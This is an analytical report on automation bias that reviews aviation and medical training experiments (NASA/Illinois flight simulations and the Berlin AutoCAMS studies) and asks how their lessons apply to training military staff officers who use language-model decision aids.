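# Automation-bias training in aviation and medicine as precedent for military AI

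## Automation bias, and why military staffs look to pilots and doctors

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists studying automated cockpits coined the term in the 1990s, and later researchers studied the bias in hospitals, law and public administration. Armed forces now worry about it too, because their headquarters have adopted decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person decides. A growing share of that software consists of language models, which generate text in reply to open-ended requests. Many of the users are staff officers, who gather information and prepare plans and options for a commander.

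Pilots and doctors have worked with machine advice for decades, and both professions have tested ways to stop people accepting it when it is wrong. Many governments have agreed that military personnel need training against automation bias, but it is much less clear how far the experience of pilots and doctors can help them design it.

### The basic terms

One of the two kinds of error that automation bias causes is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A crew might not notice that it has drifted off its assigned altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter in front of both pilots showed the drift. A radiologist might miss a tumour on a breast X-ray because the detection software did not mark it. Alberdi et al. (2009) used computer-aided cancer detection as a case to explain how such omissions happen.

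A commission error is following wrong advice from a machine despite having access to information that contradicts it. For example, a crew lets the navigation computer turn the aircraft towards the wrong beacon while the chart on the pilot's knee shows a different heading. Or a doctor accepts the dose that prescribing software proposes, although the patient's record lists kidney disease that makes the dose dangerous. If no available information contradicted the advice, the fault lies in the machine, and more vigilance would not have helped.

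Complacency means checking or monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, whether or not an error results. An officer who stops opening the reports behind a model's summaries may be complacent even if the next fifty summaries are accurate. Scholars disagree about how separate complacency and automation bias are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental literature and concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is useful for judging training, because a course could reduce complacency by changing what people check without reducing automation bias in what they decide.

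The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct machine advice. For example, a pilot might dismiss a genuine terrain warning as a nuisance alarm, or a doctor might click past an accurate alert about a drug interaction. The best-known military example dates from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgement.

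Trainers want calibrated reliance, which means following a machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The rate at which people accept its advice is not enough to measure this. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound. One officer follows the 90 sound ones and overrules the ten bad ones. Another overrules ten sound ones and follows the rest, including all ten bad ones. Both accept 90 recommendations, but the first officer is right 100 times and the second only 80. A course that merely makes people accept advice less often may therefore fail to improve their judgement, or even make it worse.

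Making a system more accurate does not remove automation bias. Romeo and Conti, drawing on earlier reviews, note that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust and so makes them less likely to examine the output critically. Users who no longer expect errors may then miss the few that remain.

### What staff officers do, and where language models come in

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a field manual on how headquarters work, makes staffs responsible for picking out the relevant information from what reaches them, continually assessing the situation, making recommendations, and writing plans and orders. The commander makes the key decisions, though the manual allows trusted staff members to settle routine ones. Much of what a commander knows about a battle therefore comes through the staff. If a staff summary leaves out a sighting of enemy bridging equipment, the commander may have no way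 of knowing.

Planning follows a set sequence, which the US Army calls the military decision-making process. The staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action (alternative ways of carrying it out), tests each in a war game, compares them, and turns the commander's choice into an order. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes how a division does this for several time horizons at once. One cell controls the current fight, another refines the plan for the next, and a third works on whatever comes after. Army observers at division exercises often see the plans cell go straight from developing a course of action to targeting, without a war game. The war game is the step most likely to expose a bad option, so some staffs have dropped an important check even before using a language model. Harrell also finds that one cell often hands its plan to the next by leaving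 files in a shared folder. He argues that a face-to-face briefing lets a fresh team ask questions and spot what the original planners missed.

Language models have spread quickly through this work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day. Before the current administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a figure from another official that is hard to reconcile with the first, though by either count more than half the workforce has tried the portal. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*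 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the portal on 31 August for work with controlled unclassified information. Officials also plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. The usage totals include a great deal of back-office work, so they show that most staff officers can reach a language model but give little indication of how many use one for planning.

Reports from individual units are more informative. The most detailed is about a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which spent a year giving each staff section its own bots, built on language models and military doctrine, and then took them to a realistic training battle in April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. The staff used the models to analyze missions and draft orders, and could send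 its battalions a warning order (advance notice of a coming operation) less than half an hour after the division's order arrived. Over ten days it also ran more than 25,000 battlefield reports through AI. It did not use the models to develop courses of action because, in Bell's view, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but Bell thought them useful for testing options that people had devised.

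Others in the Army are less cautious about that step. Its research laboratory took an experimental system, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes software that lets planners generate and compare options and is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. At the Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, 32 students tested courses of action against an AI war game in November 2025. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a dice-driven game. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that students and faculty first received two hours of instruction, which gave an overview of AI and covered how to write prompts and how people can override outputs.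 Two hours is little training, and Hauck gives no measure of whether the students overrode the model when they should have.

Officers also learn methods from one another. From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025) advises staff officers to ask a model for a first problem statement or an outline of the mission analysis briefing, but insists that planning "remains a human-centered process". An article in Small Wars Journal describes a staff exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages but averaged 20 once a model was writing them. The staff fed the model's summaries back into it, and by the third day the model was projecting enemy movements five days ahead. The article counts this as a success, but a 20-page summary takes far longer to check than a three-page one, and a summary built on earlier summaries can repeat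 their mistakes.

These mistakes are easy to overlook. The Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that when the college used a commercial system named Donovan in a secret-level war game in May 2025, the system would guess at movement times instead of calculating them. A guessed figure looks just like a calculated one on the page. Two months later, a team on an Army staff course adopted a plan from Donovan that ignored limits on resources. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount that after the players had found the flaw, one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." That is a commission error in staff work, though Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models calculate far better, but the deference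 came from the player, not the model.

### Why aviation and medicine are the usual precedents

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe behavioural evidence on automation bias in military settings as limited, even as decision-support systems enter combat, including in the 2026 war against Iran. Analysts therefore also draw on evidence from other fields. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for instance, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined incidents with Boeing and Airbus aircraft alongside Army and Navy air-defence cases and Tesla's driver-assistance system, and looked for remedies in training, design and organisational processes.

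Aviation and medicine serve as precedents partly because both have used automation for a long time. Airline crews had autopilots and automated warnings, and hospitals had prescribing alerts and image-reading software, well before chatbots could draft plans. Both professions also have formal training. Pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers, and doctors qualify through years of supervised practice, so instructors can add lessons about automation to existing training.

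The main attraction of both fields is that they can count errors. In a simulator, the instructor knows whether the engine is really on fire because the instructor set up the scenario. In cancer screening, biopsies and later diagnoses show who had the disease, so researchers can check whether the reader or the software missed it. This makes it possible in principle to check a standard like the one in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which holds that technology improves clinical decisions only if users' trust closely matches its reliability. Military staffs can seldom identify errors this way, since a plan that failed may have been the best available and a poor one may succeed because the enemy blundered.

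### Training as existing policy

The clearest official commitment to training against automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and launched at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) print the text with a commentary in a paper of the same title; Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the declaration. Under paragraph G, states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using them and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

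The wording covers staff officers. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems as well as weapons, and the phrase about approving use applies to commanders. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. The Declaration is not legally binding, and paragraph G does not specify the training's content or length, or how to assess whether it worked. The commentary states only an expectation that people who understand a system's capabilities and limits will be less prone to over-trust it.

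That expectation is open to challenge on two grounds. First, it is unclear whether anybody can state the limits of some systems. Paragraph H of the Declaration asks for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", but Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that companies have shown off language models as all-purpose assistants for everything from identifying enemy units to generating courses of action. They argue that operators will use such a system for untested tasks unless its boundaries are clear. Second, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Declaration asks only for mitigation, which is compatible with that finding, but whether the expectation is realistic then depends on which kinds of training reduce the bias, by how much, and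 in what circumstances.

A training result from aviation or medicine carries over to staff officers only if the conditions that produced it also exist in staff work, so the question to test is whether they do. If pilots improved because an instructor could stage a known failure in a simulator, staff officers need someone who knows how their language model fails and can reproduce those failures on demand. If doctors caught bad advice because they could check it against the patient's record, an officer reading a model's summary of 25,000 reports needs something comparable to check the summary against.

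## Warning students and pilots about automation bias: the NASA and Illinois experiments

The simplest training against automation bias is to tell people that it exists. A short lecture might satisfy paragraph G of the Political Declaration, and it would cost almost nothing. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether such a warning changes how students and professional pilots behave. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes five of the student experiments, two with a simulated flight and three with written scenarios. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked closely with Kathleen Mosier, the first author of the main pilot studies, who was based at Ames and later at San Francisco State University.

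### The simulated flight

The students sat at a desktop computer whose screen had four parts. In the top right, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a drifting circle. They had to do this continuously, and it required more steady attention than anything else on the screen. The bottom right showed a map on which a pink square, representing the aircraft, moved past red and blue triangles. Each triangle was a waypoint, where a real crew would report its position by radio. The students pressed one button when they passed a red triangle and another when they passed a blue one.

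The bottom left of the display showed four gauges. When a pointer moved into a red zone, the student was supposed to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three pointers were in the red at once. If the student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed.

The Automated Monitoring Aid, at the top left of the screen, announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told students that the aid was good but could miss events or recommend the wrong action, whereas the gauges and the map were always right. Students therefore knew which source to believe when the two disagreed, and the correct information was always on the same small screen.

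In the first experiment, 80 students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. Half had the aid and half had only the gauges and map. The aid failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and issued a wrong directive on six others, each a chance for a commission error. Skitka describes the aid as 94% reliable on each count, but counting both kinds of failure, it was right on 88 of the 100 events.

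### What the aid changed

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses on the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did much better on ordinary events and somewhat better overall than students without it, but their total score was almost exactly what the aid would have scored on its own. If they had handled the aid's twelve failures as well as the unaided students handled the same events, they would have scored about 95. Commission errors were also widespread. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six.

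The report's discussion of the results wrongly gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events. That would mean an average of 2.1 misses, but the totals in the table add up only if the average was 2.44. The team published the experiment as a journal article in 1999, and the trade publication Aviation Today summarised its results. According to that summary, aided students missed 41% of these events and unaided students 3%, which matches 2.44 and 0.18 out of six. It also says students followed wrong directives 65% of the time, which matches 3.92 out of six, so the report's 65% is probably the commission rate in the wrong place.

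The contrast between 41% and 3% may still overstate the aid's effect. Unaided students noticed 97% of the six unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones, although the six were not marked as different. The six were scored more leniently, since any button press counted as noticing, and they may also have been easier to spot. If the unaided students' performance on the six had been closer to their performance on ordinary events, the aided group would still have missed far more, but not 14 times as many.

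Students who had used the aid guessed that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been right. On average they underrated the aid but still relied on it too much, so excessive faith in it does not explain the errors well. Students who thought it had issued more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Errors correlated most strongly with feeling that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Students who felt this way made more errors, especially commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect). Skitka collected these answers after the flights, however, so some students may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

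### Explanation, orders and a second crew member

The second experiment tested remedies. It used 144 students, 48 of them flying alone and 96 in pairs, and each flew four flights. Every student heard that the aid was imperfect, and then received one of three kinds of instruction:

- In normal training, the experimenter said that students could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
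- In verification training, the experimenter said that they must check every directive.
- In automation bias training, the experimenter gave the same order and also explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

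Students with normal training followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives, close to the result of the first experiment. Those ordered to verify directives followed 3.31, and those who also heard the explanation followed 2.59. The order and the explanation together reduced commission errors by about a third, but students who had just heard what a commission error was and how to avoid one still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

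Skitka concludes that the explanation worked and the order alone did not, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. The report gives an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 12.80, which would very rarely occur by chance. The averages and standard deviations printed beside it imply a value nearer 3.8, assuming three equal groups of 32 crews (counting a lone flyer as a crew). At 3.8, the gap between bias training and normal training is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between bias training and the plain order to verify is not. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that an order plus an explanation works better than merely permitting crews to check, but weak evidence about how much the explanation added.

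The analysis also did not cover how the three groups responded when the aid was right. The bias-trained students may have checked more carefully, which would be calibrated reliance, or they may only have become warier of every directive, good or bad.

None of the instructions made a significant difference to omission errors. Students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and about half missed none. Scores varied so much that one kind of training would have had to cut misses by roughly half for the difference to be statistically significant, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the experiment, reports the same pattern, in which training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

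The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error. It appeared with every directive, so it did not help students tell which ones to doubt. It also appeared only with directives, so it could not help them notice an event the aid failed to announce.

Adding a second crew member also made no difference, which is more surprising. If two students each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Psychologists had reason to expect a smaller benefit, because people often put in less effort when they share a task, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

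The set-up also made it hard for the co-pilot to help. Each co-pilot had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio duties. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who saw a pointer go red had to say so in time for the pilot to act. The experiment is good evidence that a second person who has other work and no practice at sharing tasks adds little. It is weaker evidence about a second person whose only job is an independent check, as in double reading in breast screening.

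### Professional pilots

Professional pilots might do better than students, since they spend years learning to cross-check instruments. The team's first large test of this, published in 1998, used pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flights, the crew-alerting system, a screen that shows engine readings and warnings, displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

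Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew this rule and had heard it again shortly before the flight.

When describing how they had reached their decision, some pilots also tended to recall confirming signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The researchers called this phantom memory. Asking people whether they checked is therefore an unreliable way to evaluate training, because a pilot who did not check may sincerely report having done so.

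Aviation Today cites a separate experiment in which 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. A paper checklist requires the crew to look at the instruments, and the automatic version removes that step. The comparison suggests that the design of a procedure can matter at least as much as what pilots know about automation.

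The 1998 experiment also tested accountability. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias.

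The pilot data do not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful. The careful pilots may have felt accountable because they were already careful people, in which case telling a careless pilot "you are accountable" would change little. The experiment that imposed accountability from outside could have settled the question, but it produced no clear effect.

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) tested whether crews catch automation failures that lone pilots miss. Professional crews flew simulated flights with staged failures, and the study tried both explicit training about automation bias and prompts to verify. The crews still showed the bias, and neither the training nor the prompts had any detectable effect. Crew members also still had phantom memories of the false engine fire, although each had a colleague who had watched the same instruments. The best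 predictors of crew performance were how well the crew had flown an ordinary control leg and how important the event was.

That last result suggests that good monitoring depends on pilots' existing habits and their sense of what matters, and a briefing probably won't change either much. Skitka notes that the simulation included no lone pilots. The researchers had to compare the crews with lone pilots from the earlier work, so they might have missed a small advantage for crews.

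### Why a warning might help with one error and not the other

A person who follows a computer's wrong directive may not have checked the gauge, or may have checked it and believed the computer anyway. The first problem calls for training in checking, and the second for training in how to weigh conflicting evidence. The Illinois team removed the need to check the gauge so that it could tell the two problems apart.

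In one written scenario, 70 students imagined being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the student must choose which to shut down. Each student made this choice 18 times. The stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied, as did whether an airport was close by or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no overall preference. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed it. Similar scenarios about a car engine and a nuclear reactor, with 69 and 61 students, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

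Skitka concludes from this that people make commission errors because they fail to check, and that both kinds of error result from a lack of vigilance. The scenarios support this only indirectly. They show that students can weigh two readings fairly when they are given both and told how reliable each one is, but not that students in the simulated flight failed to look. The flight software recorded responses, not eye movements, so a student who glanced at a gauge without taking in the reading would have produced the same data as one who never glanced.

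In the car and reactor scenarios, students also preferred whichever source recommended doing something. In the reactor scenario they leaned towards the computer when it called for a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the simulated flight, the aid's wrong directives always told students to act, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. The false fire message in the pilot study also called for action. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect an urge to act rather than deference to a machine.

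Instruction reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which is odd if both come from a lack of vigilance. The most likely reason is that seeing a wrong directive reminds the student of the lecture, and the student can then check the directive by looking at one gauge. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts the student to check. To catch the event, the student has to keep scanning four gauges and a map throughout the flight while steering with a joystick, and knowing what an omission error is does not make that any easier. This explanation is an inference from how the task worked, since none of the experiments tested it directly.

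The pilots' behaviour is hard to explain this way. The fire message gave them a clear moment to check, and they knew what to check, but they shut the engine down anyway. Perhaps an apparent emergency leaves too little time to apply a rule that people have heard but never practised, or perhaps years of accurate warnings had taught the pilots to act on such messages at once.

### How much the student result can bear

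The student experiment is the only one of these studies in which explaining the bias was clearly associated with fewer errors, and its conditions favoured that result. The students heard the explanation minutes before the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted a week. Their task, steering with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, was far simpler than flying an airliner, and mistakes had no consequences for them.

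The aid also failed far more often than certified cockpit equipment does. It failed twelve times in about 67 minutes in the first experiment, and twelve times in half as many flights in the second. Someone who sees that many failures is often reminded that the warning was true. A pilot may go years before seeing a false fire message, and the lesson may have faded by then.

Explanation may still help professionals, despite the null result from the crews. A realistic flight has room for only a few staged failures before crews become suspicious, so a simulator study can easily miss a moderate benefit. Pilots may also have had less to gain, since the lone pilots in the earlier study already knew that one message was not enough. Together the studies suggest that explanation helps people who have not yet heard the rule and does little for those who know it but do not apply it under pressure. Trainers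 need to change the second group's behaviour, and lectures are not very effective at doing so.

Skitka conceded to Aviation Today that there were no quick answers and suggested that the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training. The 2001 crew results weakened the case for relying on that step alone. All three kinds of instruction were verbal, and none was built around failure exposure, in which trainees see the automation fail before they have to depend on it. Selecting naturally vigilant people does not look like an alternative, because Skitka found no personality trait that predicted reliance on the computer in all three scenarios.

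The students' improvement depended on gauges that were always right, that they knew were right, and that they could read at a glance beside the aid's message.

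## Letting trainees see the automation fail: the Berlin experiments

A group led by the psychologist Dietrich Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology began testing failure exposure in the mid-2000s. Some trainees practised with an aid that made mistakes, while others practised with one that worked perfectly and were only told that it might fail, much as the students in Illinois had been. The researchers then gave both groups an aid that failed without warning.

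### The life-support simulation

The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised the air supply of a simulated spacecraft in a program called AutoCAMS. Five subsystems kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within set limits, and normally ran without help. Now and then a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor broke. A diagnostic aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and, in most versions, listed the steps for dealing with it. The student sent a repair order, which took 60 seconds to work, and in most versions had to control the faulty subsystem by hand in the meantime. If the order was wrong, the fault remained. The student also had two smaller tasks that took attention away from the main one: writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute, and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

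Students could check everything the aid told them, but they had to click on a tank level, flow rate or graph of recent values to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The log file therefore recorded every check, which did not happen in the Illinois flight simulator.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings a careful person would need to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, and others needed three or four. The hardest also required the student to intervene in the system, because two faults produced the same readings. Each student's score, a direct measure of complacency, was the share of the relevant readings that he or she opened before accepting the diagnosis.

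Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared 42 students who had an aid for diagnosing faults with 14 who did not. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were correct, and during that time students who used it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. The aid then named the wrong fault, and 18 of the 42 students accepted its answer, although all of them had been told that it was imperfect and that they should check it. The difficulty of the task does not explain these mistakes, because the students had spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand before they worked with the aid, and 13 of the 14 working by hand identified the same fault correctly.

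The aid came in three versions. One only named the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the steps once the student confirmed. With each version, between 36% and 50% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Limiting the aid to diagnosis and leaving the choice of action to the student gave no visible protection against a wrong diagnosis.

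### Training with false diagnoses

The group's first training experiment had 24 participants, some of whom saw the aid give false diagnoses during practice. In the test that followed, these participants opened more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis than those who had only been told that the aid could fail, though they did not check everything. According to Manzey and colleagues, five of the 24 participants (21%) still accepted a false diagnosis at the end, and these five had generally checked less than the others throughout.

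Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, however, that the participants who had seen false diagnoses were no more watchful when the aid was silent. They had learned to doubt its diagnoses but still assumed that silence meant all was well. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they ran a second experiment to test whether the pattern was real.

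### Training with missed alarms

This time the aid's diagnoses during practice were always correct, but it failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students. For the other half it reported all ten. The experimenters told both groups that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Because students would learn nothing from a missed alarm unless they noticed it, the experimenters also asked the students to write down every fault, and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

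The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid reported the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, reported the next two, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

Students who had experienced missed alarms monitored more closely. In the two uneventful minutes before a fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. The first time the aid missed a fault, 18% of them made an omission error, compared with 80% of the warned students. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit two of 11 students and eight of ten), but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance.

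The gap had closed by the aid's second miss, when 18% of one group and 22% of the other overlooked the fault. After a single miss during the test, the warned students had learned what the others learned during practice. The students would therefore have learned the lesson at work anyway, and the advantage of the training was that their first unnoticed fault happened where it did no harm.

At the final fault, 74% of all students accepted the false diagnosis, with almost equal shares in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues take this as evidence that practice with missed alarms does not protect against bad diagnoses. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because by then every student had seen the aid miss two faults during the test, so no unexposed group remained. Better evidence comes from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. On these, both groups opened about 60%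 of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, although with 23 students the experiment could have overlooked a modest difference. The 74% is still remarkable, because the students had very recently learned that the aid was fallible.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. How closely students watched the system in quiet periods did not predict who would accept it.

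### Protection against one kind of failure

People who experienced false diagnoses in training became more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and people who experienced missed alarms became more careful when it raised no alarm. Neither group became more careful about the other function, although the same program performed both. Each experiment was small, but a later one with a different delay before testing had a similar result. Researchers trained 45 participants for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them, and tested them a week later on both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed alarms were very prone to accept a false diagnosis.

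Bahner and colleagues regard this partly as good news. Their students judged each function on its own record, which is close to what calibrated reliance requires. Earlier research had suggested that distrust of one function spreads to others, in which case training on failures could have left people suspicious of everything the machine produced. The experiments provide less evidence about algorithm aversion, however, because the researchers counted the wrong diagnoses that students accepted but did not report how often students rejected correct ones.

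This specificity is mainly a burden for trainers. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. That is manageable for a program that does two things, but much harder for a language model that people use for almost anything. A course that leaves out one kind of failure may prepare people for it no better than a warning alone would.

### One failure and twenty successes

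*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether, and for how long, a single bad experience with an aid keeps people checking it once it works correctly. The participants were 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. All of them practised with an aid that made no mistakes and heard a warning to check it. For two of the groups, the aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the session, gave five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, and failed again at the end. These groups therefore first saw the aid fail at the start of the work itself, after training had finished.

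| Students who accepted the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing the automation fail once beforehand cut commission errors by more than three quarters. There were only 11 errors in all, so one or two different decisions would have made the result much weaker. Reichenbach and colleagues report a probability below 3% that chance alone would produce such a difference. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives just under 5%. The direction of the effect is credible because it agrees with the earlier experiments on checking, but its precise size is too uncertain to plan around.

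Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others. These figures can't be compared with the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment, because the later studies counted only the readings a student strictly needed, not those that were merely useful. The five-point difference seems small compared with the drop in errors, but the average may hide a few students who checked very little, or the early failure may have made students read more attentively as well as more often.

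Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. The early failure lowered the ratings sharply, and they took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. According to the log files, students' checking stayed almost complete for the whole two hours, even as their trust returned. An evaluator who relied on questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

Reichenbach and colleagues had expected two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis makes checking look like wasted effort, so people check less, nothing bad happens, and they check less again. In the second, a failure makes people check more, and this effect is stronger. The results support the second loop much better than the first. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the final false one than students who had seen five, and they did not cut back on the readings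 they needed. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to build up. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, so the experiment does not show how long one failure would keep a control-room operator alert.

### Looking without seeing

In the comparison of aided and unaided students, 11 of the 18 who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

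To find out what such people had taken in, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown, and compared the answers with the log. The 11 students who had followed the false diagnosis fell into three groups:

- Six had skipped checks. They had not opened all the readings they needed.
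- Four had looked without seeing. They had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what it showed.
- One had discounted the evidence. He had opened the readings and could report the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four who looked without seeing said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they remembered the value it had led them to expect. The pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never displayed made a similar mistake. Poor memory in general probably does not explain the error, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

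Because the questionnaire came after the decision, a student might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and then remembered the reading differently to fit it. The timing data from the other experiment count against this, because students who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it, as those who caught the error did. Only four people were in the category, so the evidence shows that looking without seeing happens but gives little indication of how common it is.

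The Berlin data support Skitka's view that the main problem is vigilance, since only one of the 11 students knowingly overrode the evidence. They also show that vigilance can lapse while the checking routine continues. An order to verify, or software that makes users open the evidence before they can approve a recommendation, addresses only skipped checks. Four of these students would look careful in a log showing that they had opened the right page. Asking trainees to state what a reading showed, and whether it fits the advice, would have revealed these lapses.

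Students also checked less when checking took more effort. Manzey and colleagues found that they made 98% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis needed only two readings, and 91% when it also required them to intervene in the system. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself skipped the most steps on these difficult faults. They usually opened the readings but skipped the active test that would have distinguished two similar faults.

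### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In the year of the 88-student experiment, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman published the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey had just helped to show that a single failure can cut commission errors by three quarters. He evidently saw no contradiction, since the 2012 paper recommends considering experience of failures when designing training and cites the review in support.

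Both positions are defensible if "prevent" means "eliminate." Even after exposure to automation failures, 18% of students did not notice the first time the system failed to raise an alarm, and 4.5% accepted the final false diagnosis. The students also worked under good conditions, with a few hours of recent training and conclusive readings available.

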